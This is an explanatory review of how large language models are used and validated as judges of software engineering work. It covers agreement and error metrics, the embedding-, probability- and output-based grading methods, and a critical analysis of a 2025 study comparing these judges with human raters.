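# Language models as judges of software engineering work: what the studies found, and whether direct judging by frontier models beats the alternatives

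## How language models are used to grade software work, and how the graders are checked

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades or compares work by a person or another model. In software engineering, the work may be a function generated from a written description, a program translated between programming languages, a patch (a change to existing code, meant to fix a bug or add a feature), a short summary of what some code does, or a reviewer's comment on a colleague's change.

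Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran an early systematic test of such judges on software in *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* They found that prompting a large model to write down its verdict gave the best results, and concluded that these judges could potentially replace human evaluators on certain tasks. How reliable that conclusion is depends on how the judges are checked.

### What the older graders miss

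Developers usually check whether generated code works by running unit tests, which call the code with known inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. Benchmarks often report the result as Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts passes all the tests. Wang and colleagues accept that this measures functional correctness accurately. But someone has to write the tests and set up an environment to run the code, and good tests are hard to write for some tasks, such as scraping websites or training a model. Unit tests also cannot assess whether code is readable, or grade summaries and review comments, which are not executable.

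Where tests are missing, researchers have often used conventional metrics, formulas that count how much text an answer shares with a reference answer (a known good solution, usually written by a person). The best known is BLEU, which comes from machine translation and counts shared runs of words. *Out of the BLEU* (2022) states that these formulas measure wording, while what matters about code is what it does. For example, if the reference answer adds up a list of numbers with a loop, a model's answer that calls the language's built-in sum function is right but shares almost no text with it. A copy of the reference with one "<" changed to "<=" would match nearly all the text, yet the program might read past the end of the list.

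People can assess everything on the list above, but they are slow and expensive. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of software engineering researchers in which 84% agreed that human evaluation is problematic, mainly because of the time, cost and specialist knowledge it takes. People also get tired. In one study the paper discusses, people and models picked the best titles and summaries for bug reports, and the people's accuracy dropped as the session went on while the models' did not.

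An LLM judge needs no tests and no reference answer, though it can use either, and a prompt can ask it about any quality that someone manages to describe. It may score one answer on its own, choose between two, or rank several. (Some methods read the score from the model's written reply and others compute it from the model's internal numbers.)

### How widely researchers use them

*From Code to Courtroom* is a literature review that a journal published in 2026 as *LLM-as-a-Judge for software engineering*. Its searches in August 2025 found 42 studies that used an LLM judge on a software engineering task. One was from 2023, 15 were from 2024 and 26 were from 2025 up to that point. Of the 42, 27 judged generated code, eight code summaries, five patches, three tests and two translated code; some studies fall into more than one category. There is no separate category for review comments.

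The count predates all 2026 models. It covers only published research, so it doesn't measure how much companies rely on these judges. He and colleagues complain that most early studies compared their judges with people on only a few hundred samples. Wang and colleagues used 450, and two other studies used 420 and 363. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), a later audit of LLM judges for code, calls the approach "promising but fragile" because verdicts change with the choice of model, the form of the task and the wording of the prompt.

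### What to check a judge against

To evaluate a judge, researchers compare its verdicts on a set of work with verdicts from a source they trust, called the reference standard. The question determines what this comparison can establish, and studies tend to conflate at least four: whether the judge agrees with people, whether it assesses correctness accurately, whether it gives the same verdict twice, and whether it compares two systems fairly. *VeeReview* (2026), a study of code changes written by AI agents, similarly calls for anyone who uses a judge as a research instrument to test its agreement with people, its repeatability and its construct validity, meaning whether the score measures what it is supposed to measure.

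Human scores are the usual reference standard for summaries, comments and general quality. But many of these qualities have no single right answer, so two competent developers can disagree about whether a function is readable without either being wrong. He et al. object to the habit of averaging such ratings into one "gold label" because it discards the disagreement. They would rather see results reported separately for items where raters agree and items where they disagree.

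People can be wrong even on questions that have a right answer. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) tested 86 Python programmers on assertions, which are statements about what should be true at some point in a program. The odds that a programmer judged a correct assertion accurately were nearly three times the odds for an incorrect one. Poor explanations in plain English could make the programmers both less accurate and more confident. A model judge that matches human scores may therefore share the human tendency to accept incorrect work.

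Test results do not vary with taste, but as a standard for checking judges they are only as good as the tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of 731 public tasks drawn from real software projects, and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned, so they failed correct work. Others barely checked the requested feature, so incomplete work passed. Both faults distort the evaluation of a judge, because a judge is marked wrong when it rightly accepts a patch that an over-strict test fails or rightly rejects one that a weak test passes.

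Tests also leave out much of what developers care about. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written patches. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed SWE-bench's tests, for poor code quality, breaking other code, or not solving the problem.

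Expert labels, like those the maintainers gave, are verdicts from people who know the code or who follow detailed criteria. These labels are noisy too. METR included 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, without telling the maintainers which ones they were, and the maintainers accepted 68% of them. The conditions were a little artificial, because the maintainers could not run the projects' usual automated checks. Still, when experts reject about a third of the work known to have been good enough, their labels limit how well any judge can appear to do. METR adjusts for this by dividing its scores by that 68%.

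Discussion can resolve some disagreements between human raters. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (2025), raters had to discuss 34 patches before agreeing on a label. In 15 cases someone had missed a requirement in the written criteria, and in nine the raters differed over changes that went beyond the bug in question. Only two disputes were about whether the code worked. The LLM judge mistakenly passed 22 patches that the human consensus rejected, and 14 of them were among the 34 that raters had discussed.

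### Correlation, and how it flatters

When both the judge and the people give scores, studies mostly report a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. Pearson's r measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line. With x for the judge's score on an answer, y for the human score, and x̄ and ȳ for their averages:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Spearman's ρ applies the same formula to ranks in place of scores, so that only the order of the answers matters. Kendall's τ also uses only the order. It takes every possible pair of answers and checks whether the judge and the people put the two the same way round. Leaving ties aside:

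τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

A Kendall's τ of 0.5 means that the judge and the people order three out of four pairs the same way. Pearson's r, Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ are not interchangeable. When *CodeBERTScore* (2023) compared BLEU with human preferences, r was 0.604, ρ was 0.543 and τ was 0.374 on the same data. Comparing a τ from one study with an r from another will therefore make the first grader look worse than it is. Some papers also multiply the coefficients by 100, so the 81.32 that Wang and colleagues report for code translation is an r of about 0.81.

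A judge's scores can correlate highly with human scores and still be useless for accepting or rejecting work. Suppose people score five answers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the judge scores them 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5. All three correlation coefficients equal 1, but if the pass mark is 3, the judge passes every answer, including the two that people would have failed. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with a hypothetical judge that always scores 0.3 points below the human raters and has a correlation of 0.95 but only middling agreement.

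Averaging scores before correlating them can also make a metric look more reliable than it is on single answers. *CodeBLEU* (2020), which introduced a version of BLEU adapted to code, reports correlations with human scores of 0.97 to 0.98. It correlated the average scores of each code-writing system, so errors on single answers largely cancelled out. In the *CodeBERTScore* comparison, the same metric reached a Pearson correlation of 0.539. The two papers also used different data, so averaging may not explain the whole gap, but a correlation across whole systems should not be used as evidence of how well a metric judges a single patch.

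### Agreement beyond chance

For verdicts that fall into categories, such as "pass" and "fail", the simplest measure is the share of items on which two raters agree. The trouble is that two raters who both say "pass" nearly all the time will agree often whatever they are looking at. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement one would expect by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

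Chance agreement is calculated by multiplying the two raters' shares for each category and adding up the products. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) works through a case in which two raters each pass 90 of 100 items and agree on 90. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. On the usual scale, that is "moderate" (0.41 to 0.60) rather than "substantial" (0.61 to 0.80), even though the raters agreed on 90 per cent of the items.

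One of the human checks in *Fidelity Probes for Specification--Code Alignment* (2026), a study of whether code matches its documentation, had lopsided labels of this sort. Raw agreement was 0.91 and chance agreement was 0.74, which gives a kappa of about 0.65.

Krippendorff's alpha serves the same purpose but copes with any number of raters, with missing ratings, and with scales on which a near miss should count for less than a wide one:

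α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Software researchers often use an agreement coefficient to check whether their human raters agree with each other before they bring in the model, as *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) does. A coefficient of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

Neither coefficient has a fixed passing score. A sensible standard is how well people agree with one another on the same items, and *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation* (2025) uses it for software tasks. Han and colleagues found an average kappa of 0.80 between people who checked answers to questions about documents. A judge that reached 0.6 on that task would be a poor substitute for a person, but 0.6 would look excellent on a task where the kappa between people is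 only 0.4.

He and colleagues doubt that agreement coefficients are suitable for checking model graders. The coefficients were designed for interchangeable human raters who make random mistakes, whereas a model tends to make the same mistake on every case of the same kind.

### Errors in accepting and rejecting

If the reference standard settles which work is correct, a judge can go wrong in two ways. It can pass work that is wrong (false acceptance) or fail work that is correct (false rejection). The rate of false acceptance is the share of wrong work that the judge passes, and the rate of false rejection is the share of correct work that it fails. Two summary figures combine them:

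balanced accuracy = (share of correct work accepted + share of wrong work rejected) / 2

Youden's J = share of correct work accepted − share of wrong work accepted

Youden's J is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so the two measures give the same information. A J of 0 means the judge cannot tell correct work from wrong, and a J of 1 means it makes no mistakes.

Take 100 patches, of which 80 are correct, and a judge that accepts every one. It gives the right verdict 80 times, so its accuracy is 80%. Chance agreement is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.8, the same as the observed agreement, so kappa is 0. It accepts all the correct work and all the wrong work, which makes the balanced accuracy 0.5 and J = 1 − 1 = 0. Compare a judge that accepts 64 of the 80 correct patches and only four of the 20 wrong ones:

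| Measure | Accepts everything | Accepts 64 correct, 4 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| F1 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.49 |
| False acceptance rate | 100% | 20% |
| False rejection rate | 0% | 20% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Youden's J | 0 | 0.6 |

The two judges have the same accuracy. F1, a common measure that combines the share of accepted work that is correct with the share of correct work that is accepted, is slightly higher for the judge that accepts every patch without examining it. If 95 of the hundred patches were correct, that judge would also have the higher accuracy, at 95% compared with 80%.

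Kappa does better, but it changes with the proportion of work that is correct. If the second judge's error rates stay at 20% each, its kappa is 0.60 when half the patches are correct, 0.49 when 80% are, and 0.22 when 95% are. J stays at 0.6 throughout. This is one reason *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends J or balanced accuracy for choosing a judge when the right answers are known.

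Their other reason concerns comparisons between systems. If a share x of a system's patches is really correct, the judge will report a pass rate of

(share of correct work accepted) × x + (share of wrong work accepted) × (1 − x)

The measured difference between two systems is therefore the true difference multiplied by J. Suppose one coding agent gets 60% of its patches right and another gets 70%. With the second judge in the table, their measured scores would be 56% and 62%, a gap of six points instead of ten. With the judge that accepts everything, both would score 100%.

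Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. In 75% of them, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the one that ranked systems best, compared with 68% when choosing by accuracy and 62% by F1. They drew the judges' error rates at random from between 0 and 1, so the simulation included many judges that nobody would use. The advantage of balanced accuracy among decent judges could be smaller or larger.

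Multiplying by J is valid only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on both systems, which may not hold when one of them writes code that looks more polished than it is. J also gives a percentage point of false acceptance the same weight as a point of false rejection. A team that merges patches without human review will care far more about false acceptance, and should look at the two rates separately.

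## Three ways to get a grade from a language model

The error rates and correlations above apply to any grader, however it produces its score. Wang and colleagues sort model-based graders into three families by what each grader takes from the model: its internal vectors representing the text, the probabilities it assigns to words, or the text it writes.

Suppose a programmer wants a function that returns the largest number in a non-empty list called `xs`, and the reference answer is `return max(xs)`. One model answers `return sorted(xs)[-1]`, which sorts the list from smallest to largest and takes the last item. This is correct but looks little like the reference. Another model answers `return min(xs)`, which differs from the reference by two letters but returns the smallest number. A useful grader should prefer the sorting answer.

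### Comparing vectors

Embedding-based judging starts by splitting the answer and the reference into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols. An encoder, a language model built to represent text, then turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers). Tokens with similar uses tend to have similar vectors. The vector depends on the surrounding text, so the word "return" has different vectors in a line of code and in a sentence about a tax return.

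The usual measure of how close two vectors a and b are is their cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Here a · b multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and ‖a‖ is the length of the vector a. Vectors that point the same way have a similarity of 1.

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, build a grade from these similarities by pairing each token with its closest match in the other text:

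recall = average, over the reference's tokens, of the highest similarity to any answer token

precision = average, over the answer's tokens, of the highest similarity to any reference token

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall falls when the answer leaves out something in the reference, and precision falls when the answer adds something. Vectors are used to recognise paraphrases, which BLEU can miss. With "people like foreign cars" as the reference, BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars".

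BERTScore can also give rare tokens more weight. A token's weight is −log(share of reference texts containing it), so a word like "return", which appears in nearly every function, would count for very little.

Raw BERTScores tend to fall in a narrow band, so they are hard to interpret and can't be read as percentages of correctness. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculate the average score b of a million randomly paired sentences and rescale each score to (score − b) / (1 − b). This doesn't change how the metric ranks answers.

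Zhao, Peyrard and colleagues (2019), in *MoverScore*, treat the comparison as a transport problem. Picture each answer token as a heap of earth and each reference token as a hole. The sizes are the tokens' weights, and the heaps and the holes each add up to 1. Moving earth costs the amount moved times the distance between the two vectors, and the metric is based on the cheapest way to empty every heap and fill every hole:

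cost = minimum of Σ Fᵢⱼ × Cᵢⱼ

Cᵢⱼ is the distance from answer token i to reference token j, and Fᵢⱼ is the amount moved between them. The amounts leaving token i must add up to token i's weight, and the amounts arriving at token j must add up to token j's weight. A lower total of Cᵢⱼ × Fᵢⱼ over all pairs means a closer match. The method can also move pairs of neighbouring tokens, with each pair represented by a weighted sum of its two tokens' vectors.

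BERTScore lets any number of tokens match the same partner, whereas MoverScore limits how much weight each partner can receive. Zhao and colleagues show that BERTScore's precision and recall are also transport sums, but with a fixed flow instead of the one that minimizes total distance.

In the example, both methods would probably score the wrong answer higher than the right one. If every word and symbol is one token, the reference and `return min(xs)` have five tokens each and share four. The remaining token in the wrong answer is "min", whose vector is likely to be close to that of "max" because programmers use the two words in much the same places. The sorting answer also shares four tokens with the reference, but it has nine, and its square brackets and −1 have no close counterpart in the reference.

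With equal weights, the transport method has to move only 1/5 of the earth between unlike tokens for the `min` answer, compared with at least 5/9 for the sorting answer. Giving rare tokens more weight might narrow the gap, and so might an encoder trained on code, such as UniXcoder, which Wang and colleagues used for both methods. But both formulas still give higher scores to answers that resemble the reference, and here the wrong answer resembles it more.

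### Measuring how likely the answer is

A model that generates text assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. Probability-based judging uses those numbers without generating anything. The grader feeds in some input followed by the finished answer, and reads off how probable the model found each token of the answer:

average log-probability = (1/n) × Σ log p(token k | input, earlier tokens of the answer)

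Here n is the number of tokens in the answer. Dividing by n keeps a long answer from scoring badly just for being long, since every extra token adds another negative number to the sum. The score ranges from minus infinity to 0. The input may be the task, the reference answer or nothing, and a grader can also swap the texts and measure how likely the reference is, given the answer.

*GPTScore* (Fu, Ng and colleagues, 2023) assumes that a model prompted for good text will find good text more probable than bad text. The prompt combines a task description, a definition of the quality being graded and the source or reference text. To grade a summary's fluency, for instance, Fu and colleagues ask the model for a fluent and grammatical summary of the article. The score is the log-probability the model assigns to the summary being graded. The formula allows a separate weight for each token, though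 Fu and colleagues weight them all equally. A user can grade a different quality by rewording the prompt, with no further training.

Wang and colleagues found that GPTScore's published code does not match its paper. The code takes the harmonic mean of the log-probability of the answer given the reference and the log-probability of the reference given the answer. They followed the code but added the task description to both inputs, so their version needs a reference answer, which the paper's version does not require.

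A raw probability also mixes up quality with familiarity. A bland, common sentence is fairly probable whatever article it is supposed to summarise. Jia, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-shot Faithfulness Evaluation for Text Summarization with Foundation Language Model*, get round this by measuring how probabilities change. Their metric, FFLM, checks whether a summary Y is faithful to its source X using three differences:

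| Comparison | Difference | Sign of a faithful summary |
|---|---|---|
| Summary with and without the source | log p(Y given X) − log p(Y) | The source makes the summary more probable |
| Source with and without the summary | log p(X given Y) − log p(X) | The summary makes the source more probable |
| Summary without and with a copy of itself placed before the source | log p(Y given X) − log p(Y given Y and X) | The copy adds little, because the source already supports the summary |

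FFLM takes a weighted average of each difference over the tokens, then combines the three averages using weights that add up to 1. For rating summaries on a scale, Jia and colleagues gave the two with-and-without comparisons weights of 0.25 each and the copy comparison a weight of 0.5.

The method is meant to give improbable tokens more weight, because they often mark unfaithful content. Taking logarithms does this, since a rise in probability from 0.01 to 0.02 then counts as much as one from 0.4 to 0.8. But the method also multiplies each token's difference in log probability by e^p, where p is the token's probability given the other text. That factor is about 1 for a very improbable token and 2.7 for a near-certain one, so it gives more weight to probable tokens.

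A capable model is more likely to get the `max` example right this way. If the task asks for the largest number, "min" should be very improbable and lower the average. But "sorted" is an unusual way to begin this function, so it may be improbable too, and an average log-probability cannot distinguish a mistake from an unusual choice. The average also depends on length, because one improbable token lowers it more among five tokens than among nine.

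FFLM compares an answer's probability with and without the task description. This should remove some of the penalty for unusual answers, because `sorted` was already improbable without the description. But FFLM was not designed for code. If the input contains the reference answer, the model may assign a higher probability to near copies of it, which would favour `min` again.

### Reading a written verdict

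Output-based judging needs only a prompt and a reply. The prompt contains the task, the answer to be graded and usually some criteria, such as a description of what earns each score from 1 to 5. The model writes a verdict, and a short program extracts the score from it.

In the simplest version that Wang and colleagues tested, the model scores two qualities separately and then gives an overall score. For code summaries, one of the qualities is readability, where 1 means very confusing and 5 means extremely clear and concise. They set the temperature, which controls how random the model's replies are, to 0.

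Extracting the score from a model's reply can be difficult. Wang and colleagues searched the replies for patterns such as "Overall: X" and recorded −1 as a penalty if there was no valid score or the score was above 10. Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *Prometheus 2*, had the same problem with models not trained as judges. They reran those models until a readable score appeared, but admitted that this is impractical for regular use. The same model's scores could therefore correlate less with people's scores under Wang and colleagues' rule than under the rerun method, partly because the model follows formats poorly.

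*G-Eval* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) adds a step before grading. The model receives the task and the criterion and writes a list of evaluation steps, such as identifying an article's main points and checking whether the summary covers them. The prompt for every answer then includes these steps and ends with a form where the model fills in a score.

Liu and colleagues noticed that models tend to give the same score to most answers, often a 3 out of 5, and to write whole numbers even when the prompt requests decimals. Many answers end up tied as a result. Their remedy is to use the probability of each possible score:

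score = Σ p(s) × s

If the model gives a probability of 60% to a 4 and 40% to a 3, the result is 3.6. GPT-4 did not provide token probabilities at the time, so Liu and colleagues estimated them by sampling 20 replies at a temperature of 1. In this example, an average of 20 replies would typically be off by about 0.1.

G-Eval needs the probability of the model's own verdict, which can be estimated by sampling, while GPTScore needs the probability of each token in an answer somebody else wrote.

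Wang and colleagues also used 20 samples. They limited each reply to 20 tokens and had the model put the score first, so the model had general steps to follow but wrote no analysis of the particular answer before scoring it.

**BatchEval.** People who mark a pile of essays compare them with each other as well as with the criteria. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *BatchEval*, imitate this by scoring answers together:

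1. Divide the answers at random into batches of ten.
2. Put each batch into one prompt. The model analyses all ten answers and then scores them all, with decimals allowed.
3. Use the scores so far to form new batches that each mix good and bad answers.
4. Repeat for five rounds, and average each answer's scores.

Two answers that deserve 1.8 and 2.2 might both get a 2 if the model scored them separately. Side by side, the difference is easier to notice. The reshuffling has a mathematical motive as well. If y is the human score, then for any set of scores of the same answer:

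(average score − y)² = average of (each score − y)² − variance of the scores

So for a given level of individual error, scores that vary more have a more accurate average. Repeating an identical prompt 20 times produces little variety, while changing the other nine answers in the batch produces more. Variety helps only if the individual scores don't get worse, and random noise would raise both terms on the right. In Yuan and colleagues' tests on dialogue, mixed batches tracked human scores better than random batches, and batches of similar answers did worst.

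BatchEval needs 75 batch prompts to grade 150 answers, while G-Eval needs 3,000 sampled replies to grade them on a single criterion. However, a BatchEval score depends partly on which other answers were in the batch, and a team with only one patch to review has no other answers to batch it with.

**Judges trained for the job.** Researchers can fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples of good judging, instead of writing a better prompt. Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment*, fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to make Auto-J. GPT-4 supplied 3,436 comparisons of two answers and 960 critiques of single answers, each with a rating, as training examples. These covered 58 kinds of request in eight broad groups, one of which was code.

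Li and colleagues wrote 332 criteria to guide GPT-4 but left them out of Auto-J's input. Earlier versions that received the criteria often just paraphrased them. For the comparisons, the team discarded any GPT-4 judgment that contradicted an existing human preference, and included each remaining pair in both orders so that the judge would be less likely to favour a response because of its position.

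Prometheus 2 takes more input. Kim and colleagues trained it to read a task, an answer, a reference answer and a scoring guide, and to write feedback followed by a score from 1 to 5. They trained one copy of a model on 100,000 such judgments and another on 200,000 comparisons between two answers. Then they merged the copies with a variant of a simple weighted average of their parameters:

merged = α × scoring model + (1 − α) × comparison model

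The merged model can do both jobs. It comes in two sizes, built on the open models Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B.

Wang and colleagues tested both judges on software, but not quite as their developers intended. Prometheus 2 received no reference answer, although it had been trained to score with one. Auto-J received no criteria because its standard prompt has no space for them.

In the `max` example, an output-based judge can work out without the reference that sorting puts the largest number last and that `min` returns the smallest number instead. The criteria still matter, because a prompt that mentions efficiency might lead the judge to mark the sorting answer down for unnecessary work. None of these judges runs the code, so the verdict is still only a model's reading of it.

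### What each method needs, and why closed models limit the choice

| Method | Reference answer | What the grading model must provide |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore, MoverScore | Required | A vector for every token |
| GPTScore | Optional in the paper, required by the code | Probabilities for text it did not write |
| FFLM | Not needed | Probabilities for text it did not write |
| G-Eval | Not needed | Text, sampled repeatedly if score probabilities are unavailable |
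| BatchEval | Not needed | Text |
| Auto-J | Not needed | Text |
| Prometheus 2 | Part of its training for scoring | Text |

Anyone who runs an open model on their own machines can get its vectors and probabilities. A closed model is available only through its owner's interface, which usually returns little besides text. Embedding-based methods can still grade a closed model's answers by running them through a separate open encoder, but they cannot use the closed model itself as the grader.

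Later OpenAI models return probabilities only for tokens they have just generated. That is enough for G-Eval's formula, but GPTScore and FFLM need probabilities for the tokens of an existing answer, so Wang and colleagues had to run those two methods on an older model, davinci-002.

Access to log-probabilities has since become less consistent. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users quote an error message stating that log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models", which work through a problem before answering. Some users got them with GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, in examples with reasoning switched off, but again only for generated text.

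*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a thread by J_Kvt on Google's forum, reports that log probabilities were available with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash. The reply was that their absence is intentional for all the 3.X models. Anthropic's Chinese-language guide to calling Claude models with OpenAI's software, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, lists the log-probability field as always empty. The two forum threads predate GPT-6 and Gemini 4, so they don't establish what the newest models allow.

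Output-based judging is therefore the only practical choice for a team that wants a closed frontier model as its judge. The same limit also makes the methods harder to compare. Wang and colleagues used UniXcoder for vectors, davinci-002 for probabilities and mainly GPT-4o, a much stronger model, for written verdicts, so they were partly comparing models as well as methods.

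## The study that found output-based judging best

Wang and colleagues submitted their paper in October 2024 and published it in July 2025 in the proceedings of ISSTA, a software testing conference. Their strongest judges, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2.5, were among the leading models of 2024 but are well behind the best models of late 2026. The main results are correlations between various graders' scores and the scores two people gave the same 450 answers.

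### The tasks, the answers and the human scores

Wang and colleagues took 50 instructions from an existing dataset for each of three tasks:

- Code translation, with programs from Rosetta Code, a website that collects solutions to the same problems in many languages.
- Code generation, with functions from GitHub projects that relied on other code, known as dependencies. The models received a description and a signature (the function's name and inputs).
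- Code summarization, with the comment that the developers had written for each function as the reference answer.

They kept to Java, Python, C and C++, the languages their raters knew, and left out very long samples.

Twelve code models with 1.3 billion to 34 billion parameters wrote the answers. Three of them, picked at random, answered each instruction, giving 150 answers per task.

A trial run exposed problems with two of the datasets. Many of the reference summaries were wrong, so Wang and colleagues chose new instructions and checked each one by hand. In code generation, the models had only the names of the dependencies, and their answers were too poor to score meaningfully. For that task, they switched to functions with at most five dependencies and had GPT-4o write a short description of each dependency. The final tasks are therefore somewhat cleaner and easier than the original datasets.

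Two people scored every answer and could see the instruction and the reference answer as they did so. They rated how well the answer fitted the instruction and how good it was in itself, then gave an overall score from 1 to 5. The human score is the average of the two overall scores. The raters agreed well, with Pearson correlations (times 100) of 85.86 on translation, 79.70 on generation and 73.74 on summarization.

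Conventional metrics, embedding-based methods and GPTScore used a reference answer. Output-based judges received only the instruction, the answer being judged and, usually, the same criteria as the human raters.

### What the correlations were

This table gives each grader's Pearson correlation with the human scores, times 100. "Plain" means a single prompt with no further strategy.

| Grader | Translation | Generation | Summarization |
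|---|---|---|---|
| Best conventional metric | 34.23 (ChrF++) | 65.55 (METEOR) | 47.01 (ROUGE-L) |
| Best embedding-based method | 32.49 (BERTScore) | 47.35 (MoverScore) | 29.44 (MoverScore) |
| Best probability-based method | 34.77 (GPTScore) | 45.42 (GPTScore) | −8.71 (FFLM) |
| GPT-4o, plain | 79.11 | 57.02 | 23.15 |
| GPT-4o with G-Eval | 77.14 | 63.05 | 26.19 |
| GPT-4o with BatchEval | 81.32 | 63.04 | 22.46 |
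| DeepSeek-V2.5, plain | 70.27 | 68.51 | 18.10 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite (16B), plain | 46.26 | 28.28 | −17.47 |
| Auto-J (13B) | 14.43 | 38.92 | −4.92 |
| Prometheus 2 (47B) | 39.25 | 40.33 | −17.14 |

The large output-based judges clearly did best on translation. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the models being judged often translated a program line by line, while the reference answer solved the same problem in its own way. A correct translation could therefore look quite unlike the reference, which isn't a problem for a judge that reads the original program.

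On code generation, GPT-4o with a plain prompt did about as well as BLEU, which scored 55.83. Success in this dataset depended mostly on calling the right dependencies with the right arguments, and text overlap with the reference answer reflects that. DeepSeek-V2.5 was the only judge ahead of METEOR, though METEOR scored slightly higher by Spearman's ρ (67.11 to 66.39). The paper's abstract describes the judges as "noticeably outperforming" ChrF++, which scored 64.92 on this task. The body of the paper more accurately describes judges and conventional metrics as performing on par.

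On summarization, every judge did worse than ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words two texts share in the same order. The 16B judge and Prometheus 2 tended to give higher scores to the summaries people liked less. Their negative correlations would be unusual by chance with 150 answers.

The extra steps in G-Eval and BatchEval raised GPT-4o's score by about six points on generation and by no more than about three elsewhere, and in two cases they lowered it. On generation, GPT-4o still scored lower with either method than DeepSeek-V2.5 did with one plain prompt. Both methods also cost more to run, so Wang and colleagues consider a single prompt to a large model good enough.

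Training a model as a judge helped more, but the models had low scores to begin with. On translation and generation, Auto-J and Prometheus 2 beat the models they were built on by 5 to 16 points but remained far behind GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2.5. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to the two models' smaller size and to training data that included few hard programming tasks.

### Score distributions and two examples

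Wang and colleagues also compared the distribution of each grader's scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Human scores were most often between 0.6 and 0.8, as were those of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2.5. ChrF++ and MoverScore gave mostly lower scores. Wang and colleagues count the human-like distribution in favour of the large judges.

A human-like score distribution is weak evidence that a judge scores well, because randomly shuffling the human scores would keep their distribution exactly but destroy any connection with the answers. Prometheus 2 also had a fairly human-like distribution on translation and generation, yet its correlations were only about 40.

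Embedding-based scores closely followed conventional metrics, with a Spearman correlation of up to about 80 on translation and generation, which makes sense because both measure similarity to the reference answer. The large output-based judges also agreed with one another, even on summaries, where two of them had a correlation of 79 with each other but none exceeded 27 with human scores. Some agreement is unsurprising because three of these four judges used GPT-4o. The judges seem to have made many of the same mistakes, so agreement between such judges is weak evidence that they are right.

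The paper describes one case where GPT-4o succeeded as a judge and one where it failed. In the first, a C program generated random numbers with its own formula and a fixed starting value, so every run gave the same numbers. The Python translation called a standard library function and never used the starting value. GPT-4o identified that this defeated the program's purpose and gave the translation 3 out of 5, close to the human score of 3.25. It missed a smaller error in the translation, a range of numbers that was too large by one.

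In the failure case, GPT-4o judged a summary of a function that goes through the contents of a directory. The summary described every step, including the names of internal objects and the error handling. People gave it 2.75, but GPT-4o gave it 5 and called it concise. Wang and colleagues say one sentence would have been enough, and attribute GPT-4o's high score to verbosity bias, a tendency of language models to favour long answers.

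GPT-4o's lack of a reference answer may also have contributed. The human raters could see the developers' short comment, which showed them how long a summary should be. GPT-4o had only the written criteria, which required a "clear, concise, and fluent" summary but did not specify a length.

### The argument for replacing people

From these results, Wang and colleagues conclude that LLM judges can potentially replace human evaluators on certain tasks. They advise developers that the best judges can work alone on translation and generation, particularly where no reference answer exists, but not on summarization. The argument needs four premises:

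1. The two raters' scores are a sound standard.
2. Output-based judging tracks those scores better than the alternatives do.
3. On translation and generation, the best judges track them nearly as well as another person would.
4. A grader that tracks human scores nearly as well as a person can do that person's job.

The human scores are reasonably reliable. Szych and Schwerk (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code*, object that there were only two raters, and two people can share a taste that other developers don't have. But the raters agreed far too closely for noise in their scores to explain why no judge got above 27 on summarization. A bigger worry is that they could see the reference answer. If they marked answers down for departing from it, their scores would favour METEOR and ROUGE-L over judges that never received it. The scores are also opinions about the code, and people can rate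 code highly even if it doesn't work.

### Whether the method or the model made the difference

The evidence that output-based judging is better than the other two families is harder to interpret, because only the output-based methods used models as strong as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2.5. A gap between GPT-4o's written verdicts and UniXcoder's vectors could be due to the method, the model or both.

Results from the smaller judges help to separate the effect of written verdicts from the effect of the model writing them. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, which has 16 billion parameters, wrote its verdicts in response to the same kind of prompt as GPT-4o. It scored higher than BERTScore on translation (46.26 to 32.49), but lower on generation (28.28 to 44.74) and much lower on summarization. If written verdicts were better in themselves, this judge should have beaten BERTScore on all three tasks.

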